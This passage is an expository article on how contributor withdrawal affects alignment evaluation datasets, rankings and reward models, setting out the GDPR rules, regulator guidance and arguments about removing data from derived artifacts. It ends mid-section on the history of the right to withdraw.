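# What happens to alignment evaluations when human contributors withdraw their consent

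## What people contribute to alignment evaluations, and what it means to withdraw

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as people want it to. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to users. The test may concern its helpfulness, its safety or the values its answers reflect. A computer can mark some tasks, such as sums, where an answer is either right or wrong. But nobody has a formula for identifying good advice or an offensive remark, so evaluators rely on people. They collect votes between two answers, ratings on a scale, test questions, images and whole conversations. A *contributor* is anyone whose material goes into such a dataset. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

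Contributors sometimes ask to withdraw their data, which can be intimate. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations with chatbots about abortion, religion, disputes at work and close relationships. By the time a person asks to withdraw, an evaluator may already have published a ranking that uses their data, and other people may have trained models on it.

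### From one vote to a trained model

A contributor might ask for advice on caring for an elderly parent, receive answers from two models and click on the one that seems better. The resulting record contains the question, the two answers, the names of the models and the choice, often with a number that stands for the person. Many such records make a *preference dataset*, a collection of human judgements about which of two or more answers is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats this data as a proxy for what people value in an answer, which nobody can write down exactly. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

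Contributions vary in format. In PRISM, 1,500 participants wrote their own opening prompts, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100. These numbers hold more information than a vote between two answers, because they record how highly the participant rated each answer as well as which one they preferred.

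The vote's next stop is a ranking. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website where anyone can put a prompt to two models and vote between them. As Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, explain, it turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor *i* a single score θᵢ. The chance that *i* beats *j* is

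P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win. If *i* leads by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It does this by maximising the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to each vote's outcome. Arena counts a tie as one win for each model, and a clear vote as two wins for the preferred model.

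The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the operator has to fix one model's score (Arena set Mixtral 8x7B to 1,114) and measure the others relative to it. The computer also fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can shift the score of a third that has played against either of them. An operator that still has the data can easily remove a vote by setting the weight of its term to zero and fitting the scores again. Huang and colleagues ran a check that includes such refits on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer.

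Developers use the same formula to train *reward models*, which predict which answers people prefer and are used to train or score other models. The fixed score θᵢ is replaced by a number *r*(*x*, *y*) that a neural network computes from a prompt *x* and an answer *y*. Training adjusts the network's weights until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that contributors made. The trained network can then score answers that no human has read. But each contributor's vote has changed many weights, which thousands of other votes have also changed, so there is no single term that someone could delete to remove that vote.

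Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model against the reward model. The language model writes an answer, receives a score and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores higher. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) did this in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages and ranked one another's replies, and the team merged the rankings and trained reward models on them. The advice-seeker's preference, or a trace of it, can therefore shape a chatbot they have never used.

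A model trained on human preferences can in turn serve as a judge and produce preference labels of its own. Lambert notes that many teams skip human data altogether and rely on feedback from AI or on ready-made reward models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used the opening prompts that PRISM participants had written but set aside their ratings. Instead, a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition or self-expression. The participants' words thus became part of new preference datasets labelled entirely by a model. The researchers trained models on the judge's choices and used the same judge to evaluate the results. On 120 comparisons labelled by hand, the judge was right 85.8% of the time for one pair of values and 78.3% for the other.

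Rankings, reward models, the models trained with them, and the labels those models produce are all *derived artifacts*, meaning they are computed from contributions. Most of the argument about withdrawal is about these artifacts.

### Validity, reproducibility and comparability

An evaluation has *validity* if it measures what its makers say it measures. It has *reproducibility* if someone else can rerun it on the same data and get the same result. It has *comparability* if people can compare its scores across different times or versions. A withdrawal can damage any one of these without affecting the other two, as three hypothetical cases show.

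Suppose a benchmark is meant to record what adults of all ages find unsafe in a chatbot's answers, but nearly all the raters over 60 withdraw before anyone has scored a model. If the maintainers publish the remaining data and never change it, anyone can rerun the test and compare scores from different years. But the benchmark is no longer valid for its original purpose, because the scores mainly reflect the opinions of younger adults.

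Suppose evaluators score twenty models on the same sound set of questions, then the people who wrote the questions withdraw them and the evaluators delete every copy. The twenty scores are still valid, and readers can still compare them. But nobody can run the test again, and anyone who suspects a marking error has to trust the evaluators.

Replacing withdrawn questions can make scores incomparable even when both versions of an evaluation are valid, give the same result on every run, and remain available for checking. Suppose maintainers replace a hundred withdrawn questions with a hundred new ones that are equally suitable but somewhat harder. If one model scored 71% on the old version and another scored 68% on the new one, a reader can't tell which model is better.

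### Withdrawal, erasure, opting out and takedown

*Withdrawal* is a contributor's decision to end permission for the use of a contribution. *Erasure* is the deletion of the person's data. The two often go together. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays programmers' recorded sessions with coding assistants, put a "Withdraw and delete my data" button on every page after the upload. It promised to delete participants' chats, the replays made from those chats and participants' answers. This promise is unusually wide because it covers replays, which are derived artifacts. It is also easier to keep in a small study than in a dataset that strangers have already downloaded.

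Each can happen without the other. The same researchers delete participants' account numbers two years after the study ends, whether or not anyone asks. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), students donated their ChatGPT histories and could withdraw at any time, but the researchers warned them in the consent form that no one could delete a donated history afterwards, because the histories were anonymised and no link to their donors was kept.

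Opting out beforehand differs from withdrawing because the contribution never enters the dataset. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that collects people's chats with language models for public release. Users can review the last 24 hours of conversations and remove any of them before the extension posts them. Uninstalling the extension stops further sharing but leaves earlier conversations where they are. Opting out may skew a sample, but it can't change a result that has already been published.

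In a takedown, an owner or host removes the whole dataset, whether or not any contributor asked for this. According to a notice on Mendeley Data, a research repository, one dataset's author asked for its first version to be removed because they lacked sufficient authorisation to use data from Meta's platforms. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that Microsoft removed a dataset after widespread criticism and allegations that it infringed privacy. A takedown removes the source data for every evaluation that used the dataset, whereas a withdrawal removes only part of it.

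### Losing a judgement and losing a test item

How much harm the hole does depends on what the person contributed. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of 350 conversations between a chatbot and other people, whose instructions were to provoke it. They set aside 19 raters whose work looked careless, which left 104 judgements on each conversation and 36,400 in all. (Dataset makers, then, already drop contributors in quantity for reasons of their own. They do it before they publish their results, which is what makes it painless.)

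If one of the 104 raters withdraws, the test keeps all its questions, but every conversation loses one judgement and the averages become slightly less certain. The loss is greater for small groups of raters. Only 13 of the 104 were multiracial, so if one of them withdraws, that group loses a thirteenth of its judgements.

If the writer of a conversation withdraws it instead, the test is left with 349 questions. The 104 judgements of that conversation also become useless, although none of the people who made them wanted to withdraw. A model's new score then covers a different set of questions from its old one, and the two are comparable only if the evaluator kept *per-item results*, the record of how the model did on each item, and can recalculate the old score without the missing item. The effect is largest on small benchmarks. *Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024)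 presents six tests of programming ability built from public code under permissive licences. One of them has only 77 items, so each item is worth 1.3 percentage points of the score.

In many preference datasets, a withdrawal can cause both kinds of loss. PRISM participants wrote the prompts and rated the answers themselves, so removing a participant removes both, and no second person rated the same exchange. The median participant held six conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which a language model generated some of the prompts in advance, and 2,582 of these went to at least ten people each. If an annotator withdrew, the dataset would keep those prompts but lose the follow-up prompts that the annotator wrote. OpenAssistant's conversations are trees, with several replies under each message and an average of eight or nine messages in a completed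 tree. When a message is deleted, all the replies below it must be deleted too, even if they are acceptable. If the team applied that rule to a withdrawn opening prompt, it would delete the work of everyone who had answered it.

### What dataset makers promise today

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* argues that people should be able to revoke their consent and be removed from a dataset. Practice varies, even among datasets whose makers took consent seriously.

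Kirk and colleagues made two promises about withdrawal that do not quite agree. Their consent form gave PRISM participants 14 days after submitting their data to withdraw it by email. Collection ended on 22 December 2023, so the last of these windows closed in early January 2024, months before the paper appeared, and data withdrawn in time would not have been published. The terms attached to the dataset set no deadline. Anyone in it may ask for removal, and the team undertakes to resolve the request within 30 days of verifying the person's identity. Yet the same terms commit the team to making no further updates after the initial release, and removing someone would require an update. Verification may be awkward too, because the team told participants that it would collect no contact details or IP addresses. Someone who writes in years later may have little to offer as proof beyond a demographic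 profile and a recognisable writing style.

Fourteen days is a short time to allow for withdrawal, but not a strange one. Participants in *ConfLab* (2022), a benchmark built from recordings of people mingling at a conference, had three months to withdraw after the data was collected and no recourse after that.

In Google's DICES study, what raters could withdraw depended on the type of data. They could leave at any time during the study and could write to have their personal data deleted, with no deadline given in the consent form. But Google reserved the right to keep, use and share de-identified data "for any purpose and without limitation", which expressly includes publishing the ratings. A rater's judgements may therefore stay in the dataset after their personal data is deleted. This keeps the benchmark stable, but it may not respect the rater's decision to withdraw.

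WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. According to *WildChat* (2024), users had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data before they could chat. How the maintainers handle withdrawals is clearer than what they promised users about them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the most recent version of WildChat leaves out some users who asked to be removed. That paper's own dataset doesn't include the conversations, which other researchers must fetch from the official WildChat release, so anyone who fetches them after a removal should not receive the removed text.

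Finding all of one person's conversations is harder. WildChat's users needed no login or account, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out, and the dataset identifies them only by a scrambled form of their IP address and some browser details. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) judges this far less reliable than the account logins and cookies behind comparable data from Microsoft. Because one person may use several addresses or share one with others, a maintainer trying to honour a request can easily miss some of that person's chats or delete a stranger's.

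Other datasets provide less information about withdrawal. Community Alignment drew on 3,603 paid annotators in five countries, who were instructed to leave out anything that could identify them so that no one could trace the data to an individual. The published account of the collection doesn't mention a way to withdraw, though the labelling company that hired the annotators may have had its own terms.

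In OpenAssistant, moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written. The platform kept deleted messages in storage but left them out of the data it exported for training. In their account of the collection, Kilcher and colleagues describe no way for volunteers to delete their own messages, although the operators had the means to provide one. A copy of the project's privacy policy at ToS;DR's *This service gives your personal data to third parties* shows that they stored each response sent through the chat service Discord with the sender's Discord ID.

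*JETHICS* (2025) is a benchmark of ethical understanding in Japanese. Its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, has "N/A" as the answer to both whether the people concerned consented and whether they could later revoke their consent.

### Three views and four questions of fact

None of these terms settles what should happen to an existing ranking or reward model. There are three main views. The first is that a withdrawal should apply to everything derived from the contribution, so the maintainers should delete the record, refit the ranking, and either retrain the reward model or apply *machine unlearning*, a family of methods that try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The second is *future-only withdrawal*, which stops new uses and leaves finished work as it is. Biobanks, which store tissue and health data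 for research, have long worked this way. The third is that maintainers should replace the withdrawn contribution with something equivalent and release the result as a new, numbered version.

People who hold these views differ over what a contributor is owed, and evidence will not settle that. They also differ over four matters that evidence can inform:

- How far do scores and rankings move when contributions disappear? If they hardly move, recomputing them does little harm to the evaluation. If they move a great deal, leaving them alone means standing by results that the remaining data may not support.
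- Do the people who withdraw differ from those who stay in ways that matter to the measurement? Such *selective withdrawal* would undermine validity even when the numbers are small, and it would make replacements hard to match.
- Can anyone remove a contribution from a trained reward model at a tolerable cost, and show that it has gone? The demand for complete removal depends heavily on the answer.
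- Does deletion reach the copies that other people have made, and can anyone still check the old results afterwards? A deletion that misses the copies protects the contributor less than it appears to, and one that reaches them all may leave published scores that no one can verify.

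## What data protection law requires after a withdrawal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. Most of its duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A laboratory that collects and publishes votes is a controller, and so is a company that downloads them to train a reward model. The GDPR also covers laboratories outside Europe if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

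No article of the GDPR deals with withdrawal from a benchmark. A maintainer who receives a request has to work through several articles in turn, and the answer at one step can make the later ones irrelevant. Suppose a rater cast 200 votes between chatbot answers for a university laboratory in the EU. The laboratory published them in a dataset of 50,000 votes that anyone can download. It replaced her name with a number but kept a private file that matches the numbers to email addresses. It also published a ranking and trained a reward model on the votes. A year later, she writes to say that she withdraws.

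### Whether the votes are personal data

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. This test comes from Recital 26, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles. Data with a number in place of a name is *pseudonymous*, because someone with extra information can still connect it to a person. *Anonymous* data falls outside the GDPR. A laboratory that held only anonymous votes would owe the rater nothing under this law, though it might still have to keep the promises in its consent form.

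Our laboratory has the file of email addresses, so the 200 votes are personal data for it. Destroying the file would change that only if nothing else in the dataset pointed to the rater. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, note that perfect anonymisation is often infeasible, and that researchers have inferred political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from data such as film ratings and social media activity. They also cite AOL's 2006 release of search queries with numbers in place of names. Reporters at the *New York Times* traced one of the numbers to a named woman. Prompts resemble search queries, so if the rater wrote her own, they probably reveal more about her than her votes do. If the laboratory supplied the prompts, her 200 votes might not identify her.

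A rater's votes may not be personal data for a company that downloads the dataset, even though they are for the laboratory. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank had sent to an EU agency. The agency replaced the names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without the key that linked codes to names. According to the National Law Review, the Court accepted that pseudonymous data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of re-identifying anyone. It also treated an opinion as information about the person who holds it, which seems to cover a vote. The case concerned one known recipient, so it is uncertain how the reasoning applies to a file that anyone can download, including a colleague who might recognise the rater's prompts.

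If the laboratory had destroyed its key file, Article 11 would excuse it from erasing the data of a person it could not identify, unless she supplied enough detail for it to identify her. She might quote several of her prompts and give the dates she wrote them. WildChat's users had no accounts, so they would have to supply similar details.

### Consent to take part and consent as a legal basis

Any use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, which include consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, discusses the choice of ground in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, adopted for public consultation in April 2026. Besides consent, researchers mainly rely on a legal obligation, a task in the public interest or *legitimate interests*. The last allows a use that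 serves a lawful purpose, unless the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh it.

Research ethics separately requires many researchers to ask people whether they agree to take part. The EDPB says this agreement protects participants' dignity and integrity, and that the GDPR does not require it. Researchers may ask for this agreement and for GDPR consent on the same form if readers can tell the two requests apart. A participant who signs a "consent form" may therefore have agreed only to take part, while the laboratory relies on a legal ground other than consent to process their data.

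A volunteer's consent to take part in a study can be separate from the legal ground for using their data. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, lets them withdraw from the study, but consent is not its legal ground for using their data. Under its privacy policy for researchers and website visitors, who are covered by different terms from the volunteers, UK Biobank (2025) also generally does not rely on consent. It most commonly relies on legitimate interests, legal obligations and the needs of scientific research.

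So the maintainer first has to find out which legal ground the laboratory gave the rater for using her data. If it named consent, her withdrawal removes that ground. If it named legitimate interests, her letter is legally an objection under Article 21, and her position is weaker. She has to base the objection on her particular situation. The EDPB's examples are a person whose rare disease could identify them even in pseudonymous data and a person related to one of the researchers. The laboratory must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. It may also refuse if it strictly needs the data for research that serves a public interest. If it accepts the objection, it should normally also erase her data if she asks.

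Consent is a valid legal ground for using preference data only if raters give it freely, and many raters work for pay. Under the EDPB's guidelines, compensation for lost income doesn't normally undermine consent, but payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to. If a company hires full-time annotators, consent may therefore never have been a sound ground for using their votes.

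Article 9 also sets extra conditions for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The EDPB includes data from which someone could deduce such facts, so two hundred votes on answers about abortion or immigration might qualify. Where no EU or national law permits the research, the laboratory can ask for explicit consent. More intimate preference datasets are therefore more likely to depend on consent, which contributors can withdraw.

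A laboratory that relied on consent as its lawful ground for using data may try to claim another ground after a withdrawal. UK Biobank's policy allows for this. Where it relies on consent, it will stop using the person's data after a withdrawal unless another lawful ground applies, in which case it will tell the person. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent are stricter. Under them, controllers should not swap consent for another ground once a problem arises, because people were led to believe that the choice was theirs. A laboratory that wants a second ground for keeping the data should identify it and tell contributors about it before collecting anything.

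### What a withdrawal stops and what it leaves alone

If the laboratory did rely on consent, Article 7(3) lets the rater withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. A deadline like the 14 days in PRISM's consent form may limit when someone can leave a study, but the right to withdraw consent lasts as long as the controller relies on that consent to use their personal data.

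Under Article 7(3), everything the laboratory lawfully did with the votes before the rater withdrew remains lawful, including fitting the ranking and training the reward model. This rule is the main legal support for future-only withdrawal. The laboratory can also leave the published scores on its website. They are totals over 50,000 votes, and readers can learn nothing about the rater from them, so they are very unlikely to be personal data.

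Withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses of a contributor's votes unlawful. But storing the votes and offering them for download are both uses of personal data, so the laboratory needs a legal ground for as long as it continues to do either. Fitting next month's ranking with her votes would be a new use, and so would rerunning the old ranking to check it. A result can therefore remain lawfully published after the laboratory has lost the right to reproduce it from the same data.

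### Erasure and the research exception

Article 17(1)(b) requires a controller to erase personal data after a person withdraws consent, unless it has another legal ground for using the data. The EDPB accepts anonymisation in place of deletion and expects the controller to confirm the erasure to the person.

Anonymisation may suit a ranking because the Bradley–Terry model does not use voters' identities. If the laboratory removed the rater's number from her 200 votes and mixed them with the others, a new fit would produce the same scores. But this works only for votes on supplied prompts, since prompts she wrote herself could still identify her. It also fails if the earlier version is still in circulation, because anyone could match the rows and restore the number. Researchers could also no longer study how her votes relate to one another or to her age or country.

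Thirty-two regulators took part in a 2025 review of how organisations handle erasure requests, according to the Irish regulator, the DPC (2026). The resulting report by the EDPB (2026) draws on answers from 764 controllers and identifies seven recurring problems. Some controllers had no proper internal procedure for requests, some gave people too little information, and some relied on ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting data. Giving a rater a new random number would be an example of ineffective anonymisation.

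The laboratory may instead try to refuse erasure. Article 17(3)(d) allows a controller to keep data it needs for scientific research if erasure would probably make the aims of the research impossible to achieve or "seriously impair" them. The controller must also have the safeguards Article 89 requires, such as pseudonymising the data and using no more of it than necessary.

An alignment evaluation does not automatically count as scientific research. The EDPB looks for a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to general knowledge, and the potential to do so. It presumes that a project with all six features is research, and any other controller has to justify the label. In one of the EDPB's invented examples, which is close to alignment work, a start-up and a university study bias in generative AI, pass an ethical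 review and publish a peer-reviewed paper. This counts as research even though the start-up may use the results commercially. A retailer that analyses its customers to plan its marketing does not qualify. Our university laboratory should qualify easily. A company that collects votes only to improve its own chatbot, and publishes nothing, looks more like the retailer. A commercial website that runs a public ranking falls between them, and its status is uncertain.

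Even genuine research seldom satisfies the "seriously impair" test. The EDPB wants controllers to interpret the exception narrowly and consider each request on its own facts. When a project uses data from many people, losing one person's data may do no serious harm. Refusal is easier to justify when a project has few participants and each matters greatly to the outcome, or when researchers are still tracking a trend over time. The rater's 200 votes are 0.4% of the dataset, so on this reasoning the laboratory should probably erase them. Losing one of the 13 multiracial raters in the DICES safety benchmark would do much more harm.

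Huang and colleagues found that removing a handful of preferences can change which model ranks first, so a laboratory might argue that even 200 votes are essential to its result. This is a poor reason to refuse to remove them, because the laboratory would be admitting that its result was fragile. It would have a stronger case if it could show that losing the votes would bias the ranking against the views of a particular group.

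It is less clear whether a laboratory may keep withdrawn votes so that others can reproduce its results. The EDPB recognises that researchers may need to keep personal data after a project ends for this purpose, but it says so when discussing how long data remains necessary, which is a separate ground for erasure from withdrawn consent. If exact reproduction counts as an aim of the research, deleting a single vote could defeat it, and maintainers could refuse every request however large the dataset. That would be hard to reconcile with the EDPB's distinction between large and small projects. It seems more defensible for the laboratory to remove the votes from the public file and keep one restricted copy for checking published results. It would still need one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 to keep that copy, because Article 17(3)(d) lifts the duty to erase but does not provide such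 a ground.

In the EDPB's clearest example of a justified refusal, a research institute studies how a piece of open-source software developed, using a record of who wrote each part. One developer has changed his first name and asks the institute to delete an entry that shows the old one. The EDPB accepts that the institute may refuse, because the research has to reflect who was involved at each point. Benchmarks made from public code often contain such records, but most of these benchmarks need only the code, so a maintainer could usually delete the author's name without harming the test.

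A controller that expects to rely on the exception should tell contributors so in advance. National law can also change the outcome, since member states may limit or extend some rights in research, including the right to object.

### Telling the people who have copies

If the laboratory erases the votes, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient to whom it disclosed them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It must also tell the rater who the recipients are if she asks. If the laboratory has made the votes public, Article 17(2) also requires it to take reasonable steps, given the technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that she has asked for links and copies to be erased.

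How much work it takes to notify recipients depends on how the laboratory released the dataset. If people had to register before downloading it, the laboratory has their addresses and can quickly write to them all. If the file was open to anyone, the laboratory may not know who downloaded it. It would then be reasonable to post a prominent notice on the download page and release a new version without the 200 votes, though neither would reach someone who never visits the page again.

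The notice also does not determine what the recipients must do. Each recipient that holds personal data is a controller with its own duties and legal grounds, and a company may be relying on legitimate interests even though the laboratory relied on consent. Under the Court's reasoning in the bank case, a recipient with no realistic means of identifying the rater may not hold personal data at all. The laboratory could therefore fulfil all its duties while recipients lawfully kept the votes.

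### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The reward model may still contain personal data. The Irish regulator asked the EDPB about trained models in September 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

A model counts as anonymous if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. Both assessments take account of all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. The developer has to document its claim that the model is anonymous, for example by showing how it limited the personal data it collected, made people harder to identify, prevented extraction and tested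 the model against attacks.

The opinion covers AI models in general, so applying it to a reward model requires some inference. A reward model returns a score, so it cannot simply print the rater's prompts. An attacker could still submit a prompt she was thought to have written and check the scores for signs that the model was trained on it. From 200 votes on prompts supplied to her, the attacker would probably learn nothing about her. A chatbot trained directly on her conversations is a greater risk because it might repeat parts of them. The laboratory therefore has a reasonable chance of showing that its reward model is anonymous, but it has to run the tests.

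If the model passes, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the laboratory can keep using it after deleting the votes. The EDPB considers that even unlawful use of personal data in training should not affect a model's later operation if the developer then made the model anonymous and can show that running it involves no personal data. This reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a model trained on votes that the rater freely gave at the time.

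If the model contains personal data, continuing to run it needs a legal ground, just as storing the votes does. The right to erasure then applies to the model in principle, but it is uncertain what the laboratory must do. The EDPB opinion's two scenarios for models that retain personal data both assume that the developer broke the law during training, whereas under Article 7(3) a withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful. If the same developer uses such a model, the EDPB leaves the effect of the breach to be assessed case by case. If another organisation uses it, regulators should ask whether that organisation properly checked how the model was made. Regulators can choose whatever measures are appropriate, necessary and proportionate. They would have to weigh one person's request against the cost of changing the model. Biega and Finck count the lack of a cheap way to remove personal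 data from trained models among the main practical obstacles to applying data protection principles.

### What courts and regulators have decided

In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a related question, a request to remove personal details from a document in Bulgaria's public register of companies. It held that the agency running the register could not refuse to erase details the law did not require it to publish merely because the applicant had not supplied an edited copy. The EDPB cites this ruling in saying that controllers must interpret the exceptions to erasure narrowly. The ruling is relevant to maintainers of public datasets because neither inconvenience nor the existence of a public record was enough to justify refusing erasure.

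In 2022 the Italian regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in Italy from its face-recognition system. Clearview had collected their photographs from the internet without asking. The order shows that a European regulator can require deletion from a large dataset, but it offers little guidance on people who agreed to contribute and later changed their minds. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts. The court accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for the training and counted users' ability to object in Meta's favour.

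None of these cases concerns an evaluation dataset. They also leave open whether a maintainer must recompute a score, or retrain a reward model, after a contributor lawfully withdraws. (American regulators have ordered companies to delete algorithms, but under consumer protection law and after misconduct by the companies.)

### Reforms under way in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing several of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, information would no longer be personal data for a controller that lacked reasonable means of identifying the person. A new Article 88c would also confirm that organisations may rely on legitimate interests to use personal data to train, test and validate AI. Testing and validation would cover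 much of what alignment evaluators do.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the new definition in February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, they also saw no need for a special provision on AI training, but they supported a common definition of scientific research. The research definition could matter more to benchmark maintainers than the rest of the package, because it would help them tell whether they can use the research exception.

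The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that in September governments considered stating that pseudonymous data is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. Another draft from the Council of the EU (2026) dealt with passing such data on, or making it available, to someone who can identify people. These drafts matter for public datasets because an open download is likely to reach both recipients who can identify individuals and recipients who cannot.

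The member states would let companies train AI models on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, and people would have a right to object. Rudl (2026) calls this legal basis shaky in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. He reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, and that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until it does. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules in Parliament, so the text may change considerably.

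If the provision on legitimate interests remains in the final law, fewer laboratories will have reason to rely on consent. A contributor who wanted to leave would then usually have to object to the processing of her data, and her success would depend on how strong a right to object the law gave her. The present Article 21 requires a reason connected with her own situation, whereas Article 7(3) lets her withdraw consent without giving a reason.

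The United Kingdom has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. It also lets people consent to an area of research when researchers cannot yet specify every purpose, which the EDPB accepts in the EU subject to safeguards. A company that runs evaluations may qualify as a researcher more easily under the British definition than under the EDPB's six criteria. But the Act keeps the rights to withdraw consent and to have data erased, so a British laboratory that wanted to keep the rater's 200 votes for research would still have to show that losing them would seriously impair its work.

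## The case for removing a contribution from everything built on it

After deleting the rater's 200 votes, the laboratory could probably still lawfully use the reward model it had trained on them, as long as nobody could extract personal data from the model. Some people think this gives her too little, because the laboratory still benefits from her judgement after she has ended her permission. They argue that her withdrawal should also apply to the ranking and the reward model.

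### The continuing-use argument

The argument has three steps:

1. Consent permits a use only for as long as the consent lasts.
2. A laboratory that runs a reward model, or presents a ranking as current, is still using the votes behind it.
3. When a contributor ends her consent, the laboratory therefore loses its permission to run that model or present that ranking until it has removed her votes.

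The argument starts from the premise that contributors lend their votes. A photographer who licenses a picture to a magazine year by year can end the licence, but she could not demand the picture back if she had given it away. Consent forms that let people leave whenever they like fit this premise. But some projects ask people to "donate" their conversations, and a contributor who meant her votes as a gift has less of a claim to take them back. What the laboratory told her when she signed up therefore matters.

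Most of the disagreement is about the second step. A defender of future-only withdrawal would say that the laboratory used the votes once, to train the model, and now uses only the finished network. But a laboratory could instead train nothing and keep all its votes in a file. To score an answer, its software would search the file for similar answers and average their votes. This laboratory would plainly be using the votes each time. A reward model does much the same job with the votes compressed into its weights, and it would be odd if a laboratory could escape a withdrawal by changing how it stores what it has learned.

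The comparison works well for a reward model and less well for things further from the record. A chatbot trained against the reward model is more like a doctor who treats new patients better because of what she learned from old ones. No former patient can ask her to forget it. The chatbot never processed the rater's votes, and it would keep whatever it had learned from them indirectly even if the laboratory deleted the reward model. If running the chatbot counts as using the rater's votes, so does training another model on labels that the chatbot writes. Defenders of the argument therefore need a limit, and the most natural one is to include only artifacts that the laboratory computed directly from the rater's votes and still operates. A score in an old paper would fall outside that limit, because it records how the votes stood on a certain date.

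An operator that has the records for a Bradley–Terry ranking can refit the scores without a rater's votes and see exactly what difference they made. This answers another of the critics' objections, that one vote among many leaves no identifiable trace. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) make a similar point about biobanks in *The evolution of withdrawal*. Researchers may be unable to isolate a volunteer's data once they have merged it into a larger summary, and they cannot meaningfully withdraw it from results already published in aggregate. The critics' objection is more persuasive for a neural network than for a Bradley–Terry ranking.

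Even then, a laboratory that dismisses each request as too small to matter ends up dismissing all of them. Suppose 250 people each cast 200 of the 50,000 votes, or 0.4% of the data. If 0.4% is always negligible, all 250 could leave one by one and the laboratory would never have to retrain. A fair rule would count withdrawals together, for example by retraining at fixed intervals without the votes of everyone who had left since the last retraining.

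Biega and Finck reach a similar conclusion from the GDPR. They write that if a trained model contains the data of a user who withdraws consent, the controller "might" no longer be allowed to process the model. This legal argument is narrower than the moral one because it depends on the model containing her data. It fits a chatbot that could repeat parts of a contributor's conversations better than it fits the rater's reward model, which probably counts as anonymous. The moral argument covers both, because it rests on the contributor's permission and not on whether anyone could identify her.

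Biega and Finck add that the same difficulty arises once the purpose of the consent has been achieved, even if nobody withdraws. A laboratory that collected votes for one named study might have to retire the reward model when the study ended. It could avoid this by listing continuing to run the model as a purpose from the start, and Biega and Finck think careful drafting can satisfy most of the legal requirements about purposes. But drafting would not help against a withdrawal, which ends the consent whatever the stated purpose.

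### How the right to withdraw grew

The right to leave a study was originally much narrower than it is now. Melham and colleagues trace it to the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Under the Code, a subject could end an experiment only if he had reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible to him, and ending it only stopped what the researchers were doing to his body. That was nearly enough for experiments of that kind, since little continued after the subject left.

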